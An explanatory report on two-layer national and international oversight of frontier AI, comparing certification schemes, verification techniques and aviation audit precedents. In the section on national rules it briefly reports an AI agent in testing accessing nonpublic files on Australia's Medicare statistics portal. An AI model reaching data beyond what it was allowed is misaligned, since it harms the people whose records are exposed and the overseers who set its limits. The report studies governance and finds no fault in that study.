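# Two-layer national and international oversight of AI, and how compliance can be reported without exposing national data

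## Why AI oversight would be split between national and international bodies

In two-layer oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a public body in each country, the national authority, supervises the companies that develop AI there and holds the detailed evidence about them. An international organisation sets common standards and uses reports from the national authorities to judge whether each country's supervision meets them. Civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering already work roughly this way, and *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests the same for AI outside the military.

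The hard part is that the international body has to know enough to trust a country's report, but much of the evidence behind that report is a commercial or military secret. Verification means establishing that a declaration is true without having to trust whoever made it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the ideal scheme as one that shows one party that another is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets secure.

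International rules usually target frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Lawmakers often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement technology, defines a compute threshold as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated because frontier training compute keeps growing. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, it has doubled about every six months for a decade, a rate that yields a thousandfold increase in five years. Once a model falls under the rules, a model evaluation tests what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. An audit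 is broader and involves an outside examiner comparing a developer's records, practices and systems with a written standard.

In late 2026, national oversight of AI exists in part and international oversight hardly exists. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* summarises a comparison by the legal scholar Federico Fusco, who found binding duties for developers under California law and the European Union's AI Act but only a voluntary process at the US federal level. Citing a White House statement, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that six large US companies have promised the White House minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 and an outside auditor by the end of December. British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements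 with the laboratories. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, pointed out in July 2026 that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. That has not changed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 leaders proposed a UN institution in September, but it is still only a proposal.

### Why one country's rules fall short

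A company can build an AI system in one country, host it in a second and sell it everywhere, so any national authority supervises only some of the systems that affect its population. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) from the American company OpenAI had accessed nonpublic files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. The agent was still in testing, as Biometric Update notes, so an Australian law about AI products on sale in the country would not have covered it.

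One government's decisions about AI can also affect people in other countries. In June 2026 the US government directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The US government then allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use one of the models again. Accascina describes European officials' frustration at depending on decisions in which they had no part.

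The supply chain is just as scattered. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, lists Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A country acting alone therefore controls at most part of the chain, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid checks based on chip location by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that within a year of the US tightening its export controls on chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Making a phone processor falls far short of filling a data centre with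 AI chips, so the case is weaker evidence than the article suggests, but it does show a targeted state building its own substitutes.

Competition is probably the strongest reason for the split. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of an AI system that, if developed carelessly, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes care alone still faces the danger from everyone else's systems, and it has weakened its own industry. They report that lawmakers in the United States and China were backing away from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI for fear of falling behind the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, acknowledges that it is still contested whether a state can restrain itself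 alone without compromising its national security.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which both sides would do better if both held back, but each gains by going ahead. Cooperation can last if the parties interact repeatedly and each can detect a breach and respond to it. Even an impatient government has reason to comply if the others will notice a violation soon and act on it. A common standard without checks would not change the incentive to break it, so the international body needs some power to verify compliance.

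There is also a commercial case for common rules, which helped aviation and shipping grow into worldwide networks. Harack and colleagues expect that without them, cross-border trade in AI services could stay small. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, lists things that states can set up together but not alone: shared certification authorities, mutual recognition of cryptographic evidence and a joint view of cross-border flows.

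### Why states keep the evidence at home

One international inspectorate with full access to every developer would be simpler than two layers of oversight. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for something close to this. It says the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now, without waiting for futuristic technology. If both governments were willing, that might well be the quickest route.

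The history of arms control gives reason to doubt that they would be. Harack and colleagues call the obstacle the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons also learn about the host's capabilities and weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that they would expose the apparatus that kept him in power. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, trade secrets included. (The great powers also thought it unlikely that covert violations would seriously threaten them, so secrecy does not explain everything.)

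Leaks are harder to repair with AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that once someone gains access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, copies can spread without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if plutonium were stolen, and nobody can recall the copy. Each additional office that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from.

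| What is secret | Who should not obtain it | Harm from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival developers, foreign states, criminals | The holder can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards |
| Algorithms and training methods | Rival developers and their governments | The developer loses the insight behind its lead |
| Training and user data | Anyone without a legal right to it | Private facts about individuals get out, and nobody can take them back |
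| Details of dangerous capabilities | Terrorists, hostile states | Readers learn what harm the model can help with, and how to get that help |
| Security weaknesses | Attackers of every kind | A list of unrepaired faults is a plan for a break-in |
| Military and intelligence work | Other states, fellow members of the international body included | Rivals learn what a state can do, what it cannot do and where to strike |

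Examiners hold some of these secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A developer that sees the questions in advance can also train its model to pass the test while the model remains dangerous. A list of where every AI chip is located would help inspectors greatly, but armed forces that regard those chips as part of their strength will not want to supply one.

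Swearing inspectors to secrecy does little to protect national data, since they remember what they have seen. More precise checks ease the tradeoff between verifying compliance and protecting that data. Harack and colleagues point out that a check that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no tradeoff.

### From evidence to compliance metadata

Two-layer oversight is meant to approach that ideal by passing on less information at each step. The developer shows its evidence to the national authority, the national authority sends a short report to the international body, and the international body tells other states what they need to know.

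Suppose the agreed rules require every frontier model to be tested, before wide release, for whether it can help with biological weapons. Baker and colleagues use a similar rule as an illustration. The evidence is the test questions, the model's answers, the scores and the log showing which version of the model gave those answers. The national authority studies this evidence, perhaps repeats part of the test, and makes a finding, which is a reasoned judgement that the model stayed below the danger limit. Only compliance metadata leaves the country. These are short structured facts about whether a developer met a rule, who checked and when. In this case, the metadata might be a single line: model 17, biological test, rule met, accredited evaluator, 3 March. The line contains no question, answer or score. Other states may see even less, perhaps only the international body's judgement of the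 country as a whole.

When reports contain little detail, a strict authority and a lenient one can send the same line, and the international body cannot tell them apart by reading it. One response is jurisdictional certification, which means judging whether a country's rules and regulators meet a standard instead of judging each company. Metadata can also reveal sensitive information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that basic facts such as location or computing capacity may leak other strategically sensitive information. A series of test dates would let a rival estimate how often a developer finishes a new model.

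### Authentic, true and complete

A report is authentic if it came from the national authority and nobody altered it on the way. It is true if what it states is correct, for example that model 17 took the test and stayed below the limit. It is complete if it leaves nothing out, so a report that omits a model is incomplete even when every line in it is correct.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It largely establishes that a report is authentic, but not that it is true, because an authority can sign a false report as easily as an accurate one. Baker and colleagues distinguish truth from completeness in terms of computing. The international body would have to establish that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and also that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.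 A cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so even excellent proof about the declared models is of little use if hiding a data centre is easy.

Completeness is the harder property to check, because a state can demonstrate that it has a capability but will struggle to show that no team on its territory is doing a particular kind of work. Harack and colleagues think it helps somewhat that computing power is finite. If a country has 100,000 known AI chips and declared work fully occupies 97,000 of them, only 3,000 remain for anything else. That limit does not cover chips made in secret, and 3,000 may still be too many, because Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips running for months as large-scale use.

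Several techniques let a national authority support its report while keeping the evidence in the country. A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. If the authority later produces an altered record, it will not match the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that its training compute was under a limit without giving the figure. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs known code on hidden data and can sign a statement of what it ran. Recent AI chips offer this kind of protection, called confidential computing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China.

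Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Five countries, for example, could learn their combined training compute without seeing one another's share. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to published figures so that nobody can confidently infer one contributor's data. It suits statistics about thousands of people better than statistics about a handful of frontier developers, where the noise needed to hide one company could obscure the total. Managed access, the oldest of these ideas, has inspectors work on site under agreed limits that let them settle a question while the host protects unrelated secrets.

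The cryptographic techniques all depend on data that somebody has supplied. A commitment makes later changes to a log detectable, but it does not show that the log was accurate in the first place. Similarly, proofs about declared models cannot reveal a data centre that the report omits. Finding one requires a search for the building, its chips or its power supply.

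## Choosing which powers each layer holds

A two-layer scheme has to settle who writes the rules, who collects the evidence, who checks it, what information leaves the country and who decides that a rule has been broken. These choices depend on one another. A body that only writes rules can work largely from public knowledge, but one that judges individual companies will eventually want to see the evidence, so a government that refuses to send evidence abroad in effect keeps that judgement at the national level.

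### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest design that keeps the evidence within each country. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards together with national regulators and developers. Each member country would put the standards into its own law. To earn a certificate, it would have to show that it had done so and that its regulator could enforce them.

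The standards might require separate licences for each frontier model, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres. Model licensing could begin at, for example, 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and data-centre licensing at perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. Before training began, the developer would tell its regulator which data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use. Data-centre operators would account for every advanced chip they had bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

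All of that goes to the national authority. The IAIO receives information about the country's regulation, so in the example of the biological-weapons test, even the one-line entry for model 17 could stay within the country. The national regulator decides whether a company has broken its licence and punishes it if so, while the IAIO decides only whether the country is meeting its regulatory obligations. If the country loses its certificate, other members restrict trade with it in AI products and chips.

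The design covers civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expect military arms control to take longer, so the exclusion makes agreement easier. But it also means a government could escape the IAIO's oversight by putting a project under its defence ministry.

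The larger weakness is that almost everything depends on the national authority, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell a lenient one from a strict one. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO assess what a country's regulation achieves as well as what its laws require, as reviewers of anti-money-laundering controls already do. They also suggest that the IAIO could track who owns the chips used for civilian AI and where they are. If governments supplied this information, the IAIO could compare a country's hardware with what the regulator claims to oversee.

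#### Monitoring companies on request

Smaller countries may not be able to staff a regulator that understands frontier models. The IAIO could examine companies at a government's request, while the government kept the power to punish them. This would save the country the cost of building an agency and keeping it up to date. A state whose computer security is too weak to protect sensitive files could also have the IAIO store them.

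Other countries also trust an outside examination more than a country's own. Hans Blix, when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, compared its work to lift inspections. He said people would put less faith in a sign saying the building's owner had inspected the lift himself.

In practice, only some members would use this service. Trager and colleagues expect states with leading developers to run their own regulators, so the IAIO would learn most about companies in other states, which have the least to hide. Importing countries could require IAIO monitoring as a condition of trade, but this would be controversial because it extends one country's rules into another's territory. Countries would also have less reason to seek a certificate if it no longer guaranteed market access.

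#### Leaks through the monitoring body

The IAIO could become a source of leaks. Its staff might learn algorithms or training settings through their work, and intruders might copy its stored data. Having home regulators oversee the leading developers removes most of this risk from the international layer, though the regulators still need to protect their own files.

Some danger remains because writing good standards takes technical knowledge. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the compute threshold should fall by a factor of ten, but a government that explained why would reveal to its rivals that the shortcut exists. Trager and colleagues point out a partial solution in which a regulator estimates how efficient the training was from the compute used and the model's scores on standard tests, without seeing the algorithm. Other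 standards, such as tests for bias or for whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, may need little secret knowledge.

For the harder cases, Trager and colleagues borrow from the IAEA, which began to use members' intelligence after the discovery of clandestine nuclear sites in Iraq. Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, only a few of them saw the material, and governments could brief the director general in private. A state might similarly recommend a standard to the IAIO without giving its reason, although the other members would find the recommendation less persuasive. Trager and colleagues still expect frontier states to withhold some information, even when sharing it would make the public safer.

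### A standards body without inspectors

Trager proposed a version of the idea that could be set up quickly in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. Governments would found a standards body by a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, and he thinks it could be running within months. The 2023 proposal had already allowed only six months after a summit to agree on the structure. The precedent for acting without a treaty is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration.

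Members of the new body would jointly adopt standards and put them into national law. The standards might prohibit the release of models that pose serious biological risks, or require developers to accept outside monitoring and safety assessments. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. The body would certify countries that met the standards and publicly identify those that did not, but it would not send inspectors to companies. It would leave members to act on its findings through their own trade rules.

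Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check in part because laws are public. For example, anyone can find out whether the US government requires companies to report AI incidents without visiting the companies. But public laws reveal little about whether anyone enforces them. To check enforcement, the design departs from the IAIO: the body could take data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier models, and leading developers could agree to share information with it directly.

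Having suppliers report directly to the international body changes the division of powers, even though the body has no inspectors. A dishonest national authority can no longer control everything the body learns, but national authorities also can no longer filter out sensitive data. From a record of how many chips a customer used, and for how long, a rival could infer the size and timing of the customer's next model. Governments that accepted the body because it had no inspectors might object to sharing this data for much the same reason.

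Cloud companies already keep the necessary records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what they collect for billing and fraud detection: chip types, hours used, network layout and power drawn. It rates this kind of monitoring as usable now. Such monitoring misses computing that developers do in their own data centres, where no outside supplier has customer records to hand over.

Trager sees little hope at present for a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, but he thinks both would probably join a standards body, especially if their trading partners did. However, according to a commentary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, the American administration is withdrawing from international organisations and regards strong AI regulation as a handicap against China. China has announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries. Pressure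 from trading partners might still lead both governments to join a standards body, but so far their policies are diverging.

### Two meanings of an atomic agency for AI

One version of the proposed "IAEA for AI" is a central agency that inspects AI developers directly and refers violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues argued against it in 2023. They note that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers, which the treaty exempts from this verification. Referral to the Security Council is also highly political and too slow for the pace of AI development.

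*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency closer to two-layer oversight. National governments regulate first, requiring developers to announce large training runs in advance, meet security standards and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency then harmonises and monitors these domestic regimes. A companion treaty would let only countries with a certified regime import the most advanced chips.

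In Belfield's scheme, auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed usage reports with customers' identities removed. They could also test the reports remotely by sending a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation with a deadline, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unannounced training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, and nothing about what it is computing.

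This check is attractive because it requires so little, but that also limits what it can show. A busy chip may be doing legitimate work, so a missed deadline is only a reason to ask questions, and undeclared chips never receive a challenge. Belfield therefore expects inspections eventually, to look for tampering and check that the hardware matches the reports, which would take the agency beyond reading what countries send.

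Belfield would start with joint model tests and a network of national AI safety institutes, then add common safeguards, and finally trial inspections. He says building all the institutions may take years or decades. His plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous concentrations of chips, which would let regulators focus on five to ten companies. The chip supply chain also helps, because many of its steps have only one to three suppliers, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to train good models with far less hardware or to spread training over many small sites.

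#### When governments accept the leaks

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, worry instead about AI far more capable than people. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to stop anyone from building such AI until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and prohibit some research. Because the parties do not trust one another, the coalition would track AI chips and directly verify how they are used.

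Here the agreement itself sets the main limits, and a country's assurance that its companies have respected them is not enough. Foreign verifiers receive much more information than under the IAIO, and the drafters accept some risk of leaks. This is reasonable on their premise that superintelligence might kill everyone, because the loss of a trade secret is then minor, and a stolen training method is less useful while nobody is allowed to use it on a large scale. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic and military strength will reach the opposite conclusion. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

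### Starting at home and adding foreign checks

The division of powers could also change as the technology for checking compliance improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* provides an engineering basis for this idea. It grades 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, then considers them for domestic regulation, agreements between two countries, treaties among many, and industry self-regulation. The methods that treaties need most are the least mature.

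The grading suggests that national authorities could begin with cloud companies' records and with rules that make those companies identify their customers. The US government required reports of this sort under an executive order in 2023. It revoked the order in January 2025, but the paper cites the episode as proof that such reporting is administratively feasible. At this stage each government writes its own rules, collects its own evidence and decides on breaches, and it only needs to send an account of the results abroad.

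Two governments that wanted more assurance could then agree on stronger instruments, and a wider treaty might follow. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that record how many operations it performs, and these would suit a regulator metering the chips of cooperative companies. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. A suspicious foreign government would want something much harder to falsify, such as a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip.

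The paper cites an estimate that the sealed version would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, or five and a half to eight years in all. Requiring such features is possible only because there are few chipmakers, and that may change in the meantime. A layered scheme is the easiest design here to start, but governments that treat the first layer as sufficient could miss the chance to build the others.

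### A United Nations platform and smaller clubs

The 2023 proposal left open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) puts the UN at the centre of its framework. The conference is an international organisation based in China. The project's leaders were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also worked on the IAIO proposal.

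National governments would keep the main responsibility for regulation in this framework, including safety tests and certification for high-risk systems. They would report regularly on how they meet their responsibilities and submit to multilateral reviews, with public assessments of the results. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate the work, set standards and have some oversight power. International conventions could gradually make its expectations binding.

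The World Internet Conference recommends that companies and research institutes carry out standard risk assessments when they develop models, allocate computing power and use data, and that they share the relevant information. Countries would set up cross-border reporting on the capabilities and possible misuse of high-risk models. The recommendations cite nuclear accident notification and the IAEA as precedents, but they do not specify what a report should contain or separate what a national authority may see from what other states may see. This is a serious omission in a design about information, because "the model's misuse risks" could mean a single grade or the test transcripts that governments most want to keep to themselves.

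The framework proposes linking violations to a country's international reputation and providing arbitration for disputes. In emergencies, states would coordinate measures such as suspending experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing financial flows. The recommendations also leave it unclear whether the platform could order a frontier developer to stop if the developer's government objected.

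A UN platform has the best claim to represent countries that use AI but don't build it, and those countries would have reason to resent rules made by the few that build it. Trager and colleagues weigh this against the speed of a club, a group of like-minded countries that adopts its own standards. Club members trust one another more and so share more, but outsiders may not accept the results. The two can coexist, with loose standards for everyone and stricter ones inside the club.

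*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes a club of countries that could start without the United States or China. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members would open their combined market only to companies that accepted independent audits and tests before release. They would share testing facilities and an incident reporting system. The club could influence the products its members buy, but it would have little control over models that developers use only internally.

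The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes a design with even less central authority. National AI safety and security institutes would become trusted nodes in an international network with common methods and no one in control, somewhat like the internet. This would help prepare for any of the other designs, because countries cannot easily compare reports if their institutes test models differently. But a network alone gives nobody the power to decide that a country has failed to comply.

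### Where the European Union draws the line

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working example of two-layer oversight. Each of the 27 member states appoints authorities to supervise most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. But under Article 88, only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises compliance with the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, the large models on which others build their products.

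Under this arrangement, the upper layer supervises developers directly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the condition for the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access, including to source code. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking the compute figures developers report.

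The Act's preamble justifies the split on the grounds that the Commission can make best use of specialists gathered in one place. This reasoning holds up well. A local authority is well placed to judge a tool for screening job applicants, because the tool operates under local labour law. But a general-purpose model is the same in every country, and only a few companies make the most capable ones. If all 27 countries examined each model separately, they would repeat the same work and keep the same secrets in 27 offices.

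The two layers still need each other's information. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office can generally supervise both, which avoids the problem.

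The EU gives its most sensitive cases to the upper layer, while the IAIO would leave them with national regulators. The difference is probably because most EU members have no frontier developer, so they had few secrets to lose by letting Brussels oversee frontier models. They had also accepted the authority of the Commission, and of the courts that can overrule it, long before the Act. The United States and China have the leading developers and no common court. The European case is good evidence for centralising scarce expertise among countries that already share institutions, but it does not show that rival powers would do the same.

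### Comparing the designs

No design does well on every criterion. A scheme that places few demands on states tends to rely heavily on their honesty, and reducing that reliance usually means they must share more information.

| Design | Intrusiveness | Speed of set-up | Leak risk | Dependence on honest national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Low, unless a state asks for company monitoring | Months to agree on the structure; longer to build national regulators | Low, mainly through standards and staff | Very high |
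| Standards body with data from suppliers | Moderate: no inspectors, but company data | Months, if governments agree | Moderate, depending on the detail of the data | Moderate |
| Agency that monitors domestic regimes | Moderate, rising once inspections begin | Years or decades | Low for anonymised reports, higher for inspections | High at first, then lower |
| Direct international verification | High | Slow while political will is lacking | High | Low |
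| Domestic rules with later foreign checks | Low at first | Immediate for cloud records; five and a half to eight years for sealed chip meters | Low at first; later it depends on the hardware | High at first, then lower |
| UN-centred platform | Unsettled | Slow if it needs conventions | Unsettled, because the contents of reports are open | High |
| EU AI Act | High for general-purpose models | Already law | Moderate, concentrated in one office | Low for general-purpose models, high for most other systems |

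Certifying countries makes most sense where governments want access to one another's markets and have reasonable confidence in one another's regulators. It is poorly suited to a contest in which one undeclared model could bring a decisive military advantage, because the temptation to cheat would be greatest in the states whose assurances the IAIO has to trust. Data from suppliers would help if developers rent most of their computing power, but suppliers know less as developers build more of their own.

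Belfield's agency depends on chips staying scarce and governments staying patient. Direct verification becomes plausible if governments come to fear the technology more than each other's spies, and a bad enough accident could quickly cause that. The UN has an advantage in setting a modest standard that nearly every country will accept. For governments that agree on very little, domestic rules that leave room for later checks are probably the best place to start, because they are of some use even to a government that never signs a treaty.

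None of these designs has national authorities send only compliance metadata, so a scheme that does this has to combine parts from several. It can take the certificate for countries and the rule that evidence stays with the national regulator from Trager and colleagues, and regular reporting by states from the World Internet Conference. The entries in those reports might resemble Belfield's anonymised usage reports. Cloud companies' records could provide a check that does not pass through the national authority, as in Trager's later design.

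The parts would need to be altered to fit together. Belfield's anonymised reports go to auditors of data centres, who may see many customers. An international body would read reports about the few companies that train frontier models, and a report from a country with only one such company would identify it even with the name removed.

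## Grading national regulators: aviation audits and anti-money-laundering reviews

An international body that certifies countries needs a way to grade a regulator without inspecting the companies under it. Aviation and finance have done this for more than two decades, which is why *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) and Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) treat them as precedents for AI. Their experience is encouraging about getting countries to pass laws, but much less so about getting them to apply those laws.

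### An aviation audit, step by step

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes safety standards for civil aviation. Each member puts them into its own law and supervises its own airlines, airports and air traffic control. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well members do this. ICAO says it audits only the government authority responsible for the industry, not the industry itself.

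An audit builds on the state's own account. The authority fills in a questionnaire about aviation in the country and answers a standard list of protocol questions. It marks each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). The edition that auditors used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

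The questions cover eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and eight "critical elements" of oversight. A state has to set up five of these elements: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an adequately funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three require it to license companies and people, keep inspecting them, and get problems fixed. A country that builds no aircraft can mark the questions about aircraft design as not applicable, so they don't lower its score. Countries without a frontier AI developer would need the same option.

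The burden of proof is on the state. If ICAO cannot obtain enough evidence that the state complies, it issues a finding and changes the answer to "not satisfactory". An authority that claims to inspect its airlines would therefore need to produce its inspection plan, its reports and some record of how the faults were handled. ICAO can review laws and written procedures from its headquarters, but it generally has to visit the state to check whether people follow them. It can also send a mandatory information request, and a late or incomplete reply can itself lead to a finding.

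The answers produce a score called effective implementation:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and 490 of its answers are satisfactory, the country scores 70%. Every question has the same weight, whether it concerns the wording of a regulation or the grounding of an unsafe airline.

ICAO reports urgent failures separately from its percentage scores, as significant safety concerns. It declares one when a state allows an immediate risk, for example by letting an airline keep flying without meeting the minimum requirements for its certificate. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state, and each can decide how to treat flights from that country. Such declarations are rare. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new safety concern that year.

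For each finding, the state files a corrective action plan. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority says it records the actions it has taken, with evidence, in an online module. ICAO closes the finding only after verifying that evidence, sending a validation mission if necessary.

In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. The Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new authority, which re-examined the airlines' certificates, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. Although ICAO graded only the regulator, the airlines lost business because of its failings, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator.

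### Public scores and restricted findings

Anyone can use ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*, to look up a country's score in each subject area and read what a significant safety concern means. Only governments receive the detailed findings behind such a concern. The working platform, which according to ICAO also shows the progress of corrective plans, is restricted to authorised users.

An AI body could copy these tiers, but it would have to change where auditors review the evidence. On validation missions, ICAO's experts collect evidence in the country and validate it at headquarters. That is tolerable for airport inspection records, but auditors would have to read records of a frontier model's weaknesses in the national authority's offices and leave with only their conclusions.

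ICAO put the world average at 69% for 2025, barely above the 68.67% of a year earlier. The average conceals a wide spread, which is clearest when laws are set beside practice. These are regional averages at the end of 2024:

| Region | Aviation law | Continuing inspection | Fixing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 68.0% | 60.9% |
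| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% |
| South America | 78.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 74.5% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| World | 78.3% | 63.1% | 57.1% |

Western and Central Africa scores almost the same as Europe for its laws but about half as high for getting problems fixed, so an audit of laws alone would show little difference between the two regions.

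Ten years of auditing have not closed the gap. Between 2014 and 2024, world scores for the five things a state sets up rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while scores for licensing, inspecting and fixing problems rose by about 3.7. Shortages of money and staff explain much of this. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays more. AI authorities will probably find this harder, because they have to recruit from the same small pool as the laboratories.

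### Weaknesses of the aviation score

A good score can go out of date, so old scores are unreliable. Among countries that ICAO had audited more than once, it recorded 50 cases of improvement, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 cases of decline, by an average of 15.3 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that auditing helps, and on balance it may be right.

Many of the grades are old. ICAO carried out six validation missions and 15 audits in 2025, and at 15 audits a year it would take nearly 13 years to audit every member once. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 states, but only 159 had received any visit or check since the current system replaced the old audit cycle. The programme depends on experts whom governments nominate or lend, and had 114 auditors on its roster. States can also postpone an audit, and ten activities were postponed at their request between 2022 and 2024.

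Regulators also tailor their work to the audit. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often write technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions, although inspectors need guidance on what to verify and how. An expert group that reviewed the programme for ICAO found that some questions had nothing to do with safety oversight and so distorted the score.

ICAO has responded to some of this. It now calculates a separate score covering licensing, inspection and the correction of safety problems, and another for priority questions with a large effect on operational safety. It also plans its audits by risk, taking account of earlier results and air traffic volume. Both changes would suit AI oversight, where a regulator's leniency matters far more if it oversees a frontier developer.

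It is harder to establish whether the audits make flying safer. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 even though traffic has grown, and ICAO partly credits its programme, alongside better technology and other measures. Because the programme is worldwide, there is no unaudited group of countries for comparison, so researchers cannot use the accident figures to separate its effect from the others.

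### The duty to report differences

Between audits, aviation relies on a simpler method, in which states report their own departures from international standards. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable to follow, but the state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs all the other members.

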